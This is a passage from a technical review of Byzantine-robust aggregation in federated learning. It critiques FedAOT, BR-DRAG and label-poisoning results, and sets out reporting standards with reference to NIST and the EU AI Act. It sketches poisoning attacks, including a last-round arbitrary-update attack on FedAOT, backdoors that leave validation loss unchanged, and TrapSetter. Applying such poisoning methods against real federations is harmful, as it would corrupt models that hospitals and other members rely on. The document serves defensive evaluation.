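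BackFed is suited to testing backdoor attacks across many devices. It supports client sampling, natural data splits and large client pools, and with its parallel design it ran over seven times faster than FLPoison at 100 clients per round. Its attackers don't know the aggregation rule, so the tester has to add an adaptive attack. The tester must also measure each trigger's success rate on a clean model and keep the value of f fixed. TFLlib supports similar tests but has results only for FedAvg.

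BackDFL is the only one of the four suites built for federated learning without a server. An operator should replace the default network with their own, since a defence that works in one network may fail in another.

None of the published results covers adapters for large language models, so a tester would have to build that part. For small models, a modest test can be run in a few hours. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* tested four rules under five attacks and one attack-free condition in about 41 minutes per seed on one ordinary machine, so five seeds would take under four hours. The paper also illustrates a mistake that is easy to make with any suite. It picked the best settings using one seed and then included that seed in the final average, which makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

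## Judging a claim that an aggregation rule is robust

Most people who need to know whether an aggregation rule is robust will read someone else's test instead of running their own. The claims in papers and vendor reports are often broader than the evidence. A good result supports a narrower statement, such as "this version of the rule, with these settings, kept accuracy above 90% on this split of this dataset when 20% of clients were malicious and used one of these five attacks." A claim that changes any of these conditions needs new evidence.

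A rule can fail even after a change that seems to make its task easier, such as a drop in the share of malicious clients. Yue and colleagues found this with FreqFed, which groups similar updates and averages the largest group. On average over their attacks, FreqFed held up with 20% to 50% malicious clients, but it failed with only 10% under the relocated orthogonal perturbation attack. When malicious updates are this few, they tend not to form their own group, and the clustering merges them with the honest ones.

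### Five questions for the reader

1. What does the server know besides the client updates?
2. What could the attackers do, and did any of them adapt to this rule?
3. At which attacker shares does the rule beat the plain mean, and could the operator face those shares?
4. Did the competing rules have the same information?
5. Do the conclusions go further than the experiments?

The first question affects how to read everything else, because no rule can guarantee a useful result from the updates alone once half of the clients are malicious. A good score at or beyond that point means the server had extra information or the attack was weak.

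### The questions applied to FedAOT

Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, propose a rule called FedAOT and report 97.8% accuracy on MNIST with 90% malicious clients. The rule gives each client a weight kᵢ and adjusts it during training:

1. All clients start with equal weights.
2. In each round, the server averages the clients' models using the current weights.
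3. It measures the loss L of the averaged model on a small labelled validation set of its own.
4. It changes each weight to kᵢ − η · ∂L/∂kᵢ, where η is a small step size. A client whose model increases the loss loses weight.
5. It rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them in the next round.

The validation set lets the server tell a helpful minority from a harmful majority, so the 90% result doesn't contradict the one-half limit. But any guarantee then depends on the validation data. The paper doesn't give the size of the set, and it leaves better ways of building one to future work.

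In the experiments, every malicious client adds one to each label, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0, and then trains normally. This is data poisoning by attackers who don't adapt their attack to the aggregation rule. The table gives accuracy on MNIST.

| Malicious share | FedAOT | Plain mean | FoolsGold | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 98.4–98.8% | over 98% | over 98% | over 98% |
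| 40% | 97.7% | 92.9% | about 94% | about 88% |
| 45–50% | 97.9% (at 50%) | 81.2% | below 77% | 70.9% |
| 70% | 98.2% | below 2% | below 2% | below 2% |
| 90% | 97.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

FedAOT has a clear advantage when at least 40% of clients are malicious. At 20% to 30%, already more than many federations are likely to face, the plain mean does about as well. The difference comes from how FedAOT weights clients. In a Fashion-MNIST run with 20 clients, Das and Sen found that the weights stayed nearly equal when 20% of the clients were malicious, so FedAOT was close to the plain mean. When 90% were malicious, the two honest clients received almost all the weight.

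Accuracies below 2% also need scrutiny. Das and Sen describe the older rules as near randomness at 3% to 4% accuracy, but random guessing among ten digits would give 10%. The models had probably learned the attackers' labels well, because most clients were training on those labels.

Das and Sen discuss FLTrust, the most relevant competitor because it also uses trusted data on the server, but they don't test it. The three rules they tested have no such data, so their collapse once more than half of the clients were malicious was to be expected. Das and Sen exclude Krum as too unstable, because one wrong selection can ruin the model. That worry is reasonable when most clients are malicious, but Krum has a guarantee when 20% to 40% are malicious if there are enough clients, so results at those shares would have been informative.

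FedAOT's evaluation lacks an even simpler control, a model that the server trains on its validation set alone, ignoring the clients. If that model reached 95% accuracy on MNIST, FedAOT's 97.8% would mean that the clients' data added about three points.

The paper's claims go well beyond its experiments. The abstract mentions combinations of noise and backdoors, a wide range of attacks and previously unseen scenarios, but the experiments include only one attack. The introduction claims a defence for clients with differing data, but Das and Sen don't specify how they split the images. The result at 90% suggests that the clients had similar data, since a model could hardly learn ten classes from two honest clients if each had only a few of them. Das and Sen do acknowledge in their conclusion that FedAOT needs more testing on highly uneven data.

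The results include no run without an attack and no measure of the spread between seeds. Accuracy on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, falls to 88.2% with 70% malicious clients and rises to 92.2% with 80%, so chance may account for differences of several points.

### An attack that FedAOT's test leaves out

The order of steps in FedAOT suggests an adaptive attack. FedAOT averages the models first and adjusts the weights afterwards, so the weights in any round reflect only the clients' earlier behaviour. A client can behave honestly until the last round and then send an arbitrary model.

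Suppose that in the last round of training, 20 clients have equal weights and the model has one parameter. Nineteen honest clients send 1, and the malicious one sends −39. The result is 0.05 × 19 − 0.05 × 39 = −1. The validation loss would jump, but too late for the server to reduce the attacker's weight. Within a single round, FedAOT is a weighted mean with fixed weights, and like every such mean, it lets one client with nonzero weight shift the result by any amount.

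A server could prevent this attack simply by checking the validation loss before accepting each new model and keeping the old one if the loss jumps. A more careful attacker would then send an update that leaves the validation loss almost unchanged, such as a backdoor. FedAOT also depends on recognising clients from one round to the next, so it can't be used with phones that take part only once.

The paper supports the narrower claim that, given a trustworthy validation set, learned weights can identify clients that consistently train on shifted labels, even when those clients are a large majority. A federation worried about members with systematic labelling errors could reasonably try the method.

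### How much of the work the server's data do

A second rule with trusted data shows what a fuller test looks like. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose BR-DRAG. The server trains on its own vetted dataset, 3,000 examples by default, and obtains a reference update r. It then replaces each client update u with

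v = (1 − λ) · (‖r‖/‖u‖) · u + λ · r, where λ = c · (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between u and r, and c is 0.5 in the tests under attack. An update that points the same way as r keeps its direction, while one that points the opposite way gets λ = 1, so the server replaces it with r. With c = 0.5, the component of v along r has length ‖r‖ · (1 + cos²θ)/2, which is at least half the length of r. The average of all the modified updates therefore moves the model at least half as far in the server's direction as r would, however many clients are malicious.

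This explains why the rule can work when more than half of the clients are malicious. An attacker can still push sideways by up to about 0.65 times the length of r, which could be enough to plant a backdoor. Xiao and colleagues tested five untargeted attacks but no backdoors.

The BR-DRAG experiments are stronger than FedAOT's in other ways. They include FLTrust, and one test put FLTrust's trust score into BR-DRAG with everything else unchanged, which showed that BR-DRAG's correction step helps. The experiments used 60% malicious clients for three of the attacks, and also tested Min-Max and Min-Sum. When 5% of the server's examples were deliberately corrupted, BR-DRAG did about as well as FLTrust did with clean data. Removing three classes from the server's dataset lowered accuracy, because the reference update was then computed without examples of those classes.

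But here too, there is no comparison with a model trained only on the server's data. Under sign flipping, the rule turns many malicious updates into something close to r, so much of the training may come from the server's own 3,000 examples.

### When the plain mean beats robust rules

In FedAOT's test, the plain mean beat the geometric median when 40% of clients were malicious. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* explains how a result like this can happen when attackers can change any number of their own labels but must otherwise train and report normally.

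Let δ be the share of poisoned clients, g the average honest gradient and p the average poisoned gradient. The mean of all the clients is (1 − δ)g + δp, so its error is δ(p − g). If no poisoned gradient is further than A from g, the error is at most δA. The mean fails when a client can send any vector, because A is then unlimited, but a client that only changes labels can't make A unlimited. In softmax regression, a simple kind of classifier, the gradient for one example is never longer than twice the length of its input, whatever label it has.

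A robust rule's error depends on a different distance, ξ, which is how far the furthest honest gradient lies from g. When clients have similar data, ξ is small and robust rules do well. When each client has only one class, ξ is about as large as A. An honest client with only sevens then looks as unusual as a client with wrong labels, so a rule that suppresses unusual updates also suppresses honest ones.

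The next table gives the paper's bounds on the squared gradient that remains after long training when A and ξ are similar. The last two columns are in units of ξ² and ignore constant factors. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average of the remaining updates.

| Rule | Order of the bound | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ² / (1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
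| FABA | δ²ξ² / (1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.100 | 0.30 |

The paper also proves that no method can achieve a better order than δ² · min(A², ξ²) without knowing which clients are poisoned. The mean achieves that order here, which is a strong result. The comparison with the other rules is weaker because their bounds are only upper limits, so their true errors may be smaller.

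The experiments trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients, one of them poisoned. The table gives accuracy for three Dirichlet splits, with none and with all of the poisoned client's labels flipped, where flipping changes each label b to 9 − b. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, groups the clients' gradients and discards suspicious groups.

| Rule | α = 5, clean | α = 5, flipped | α = 0.1, clean | α = 0.1, flipped | α = 0.01, clean | α = 0.01, flipped |
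|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 94.6 | 85.1 |
| Centred clipping | 93.9 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 83.1 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| FABA | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 77.3 |
| LFighter | 94.2 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.3 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 72.6 |

On the most uneven split, the mean has the highest accuracy under attack, even though it also loses the most accuracy to the attack. It loses 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean and 5.2 for LFighter, but the other rules are 3 to 14 points less accurate than the mean when there is no attack. "More robust" in the title therefore refers to accuracy under attack, since the mean would rank last if the rules were compared only by accuracy lost.

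At α = 0.1, LFighter and FABA beat the mean by 11 points when the poisoned client flipped all its labels, but the mean was ahead when the client flipped 40% or fewer. LFighter did better with a fully poisoned client than with none, perhaps because it discards an honest group when there is no malicious one.

The conclusion therefore depends on several conditions:

- The attacker changes only labels.
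- Honest clients differ very strongly. With similar data and softmax regression, the mean was clearly the worst rule under attack.
- All clients have equal amounts of data, so none can gain weight by claiming more.
- The aim is to lower ordinary accuracy. The experiments contain no backdoors.

In a hospital federation, swapped diagnosis codes would meet the first condition, but faulty software that sends updates a thousand times too large would not. An operator who can't rule out the second kind of fault shouldn't rely on this result, even if every member is honest.

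*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the finding to federations without a server. It reports that, with highly uneven data, a weighted mean can beat robust rules in any of three situations: when poisoned clients make up a smaller share of the whole network than of a client's immediate neighbours, when the links between honest clients don't connect them all, or when those links are few and the poisoned share among neighbours is high. In these cases a client using a robust rule has to judge its neighbours from a poor local sample. The result covers more kinds of network than the earlier finding but is still restricted to label poisoning.

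### Choosing when no rule wins everywhere

An operator has to weigh how much accuracy a rule preserves under attack against how much it loses when nobody attacks. Malkani's results for the largest skin centre allow a rough estimate of this trade-off.

With every rule unweighted, the median scores 5.3 points below the mean in a clean run and 2.5 above it when that centre attacks. Its expected score is therefore higher than the mean's only if the chance of an attack exceeds 5.3 / (5.3 + 2.5), or 68%. Centred clipping scores 0.2 points below the mean in a clean run and 5.6 above it under attack, so its threshold is about 3%. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, but judging whether it exceeds 3% is easier than estimating it exactly.

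This calculation uses average damage from fairly simple attacks. A stronger attack on the mean would lower both thresholds. If a bad model could injure patients, the operator should instead set a minimum acceptable score, drop every rule whose worst result falls below it, and compare the remaining rules on clean accuracy.

### Letting the server switch rules

Yue and colleagues propose running several rules in every round instead of choosing one. They tested this with 30 clients on phone movement data, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Used alone, centred clipping failed under relocated orthogonal perturbation on all three tasks, while DnC resisted several untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST but not the backdoor attacks 3DFed and Neurotoxin.

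The hybrid defence has two versions. In the first, the server applies each rule's output to the model, measures the loss on a reference set of 100 examples, and keeps the model with the lowest loss. In the second, which needs no reference data, the server passes the outputs of all the rules to a final rule, FreqFed by default.

Neither version won every comparison, but both avoided the worst failures. Their average accuracy loss across the attacks stayed well below 10 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 30% to 50% malicious clients. They also withstood attackers that split into two groups or changed methods between rounds. FreqFed, by contrast, withstood Neurotoxin and inner product manipulation separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other.

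The hybrid defence has weak points of its own:

- **Backdoors.** The server could select a backdoored model because its loss on the 100 ordinary examples is lowest. The study's measure of damage, the change in test accuracy, has the same blind spot.
- **A small reference set.** If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of four points. Yue and colleagues also suspect that repeated use of the same examples causes overfitting. Under Min-Max on CIFAR-10, the version with reference data sometimes did worse than the version without.
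- **Settings.** If the set includes Krum, DnC or the trimmed mean, the operator still has to choose f.
- **Running time.** On CIFAR-10, aggregation took 1.33 seconds with reference data and 1.57 without, compared with 0.30 for Krum. Running the rules in parallel would reduce this, and it hardly matters if clients train for minutes.

Yue and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence, a step many papers omit. In this attack, TrapSetter, the attacker first trains normally to predict the next global model. It then searches nearby models for the one with the lowest accuracy and sends an update intended to move the global model there. When more than 30% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter lowered the accuracy of the hybrid with reference data by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did. A larger reference set reduced the damage.

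Some rules are more vulnerable to other attacks than to TrapSetter. For instance, inner product manipulation can do more harm to Krum and the trimmed mean. A report on a switching server should therefore include attacks on the individual rules and at least one on the switching itself.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

In its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes altered updates from malicious clients as model poisoning, which can either lower accuracy in general or plant a backdoor. NIST lists robust aggregation rules as a mitigation, but warns that a determined attacker can get past them by taking the defence into account when searching for a harmful update. It adds that clipping and differential privacy help only partly and usually reduce accuracy.

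The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and doesn't set a test for aggregation rules. It has no required attacks, attacker share or pass mark. But its warning gives readers a reason to demand that any report include an adaptive attack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law but applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical and credit-scoring systems. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, among other attacks.

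Article 15 of the Act uses "model poisoning" differently from the federated learning literature. There it means attacks on pre-trained components used in training, while "data poisoning" means manipulation of the training dataset. A hospital that sends a fabricated update does not fit neatly under either term. The article also requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their performance. This may cover an intruder who takes over a client, but it less clearly covers a member of the federation who misbehaves. A provider would be unwise to assume that such cases are exempt, since the general duty of robustness still applies.

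Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a test for aggregation. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the "appropriate" level of robustness depends on the system. A claim that a federation complies with Article 15 therefore doesn't show which attacks its aggregation rule has been tested against.

### What a report must state

Until an official test exists, a reader has to rely on what the testers disclose. A report should contain:

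- **The rule:** its exact version, all settings, the software version, and whether the federation meets the rule's conditions on client numbers and weights.
- **The server's steps:** weighting, clipping, noise, secure aggregation and optimiser, in the order in which the server applies them.
- **Extra information:** any trusted data on the server, with their size, source and missing classes, and the accuracy of a model trained on those data alone.
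- **The federation:** the total number of clients, the number per round, how the server selects them, and how the data differ between them.
- **The attackers:** their goal, what they know, whether they alter data or updates, and how many there are in total and per round.
- **The assumed f:** its value, who chose it, and results when the actual f is higher and lower.
- **The attacks:** each attack's strength and how the testers searched for it, including at least one adaptive attack and, if backdoors matter, one backdoor.
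- **The training:** the model, number of local steps, number of rounds, and the tuning effort for each rule.
- **The controls:** the plain mean with and without the attack, the rule without the attack, and the rule with the attackers absent.
- **The results:** late-round accuracy for every attack, the worst result, backdoor success with its clean baseline, and accuracy for the worst-served client and class.
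- **The uncertainty:** the number of seeds, the meaning of any "±", the size of the test sets and the number of collapsed runs.
- **The limits of the claim:** the highest attacker share at which the rule still met a target set in advance, and the attacks and conditions that the testers left out.
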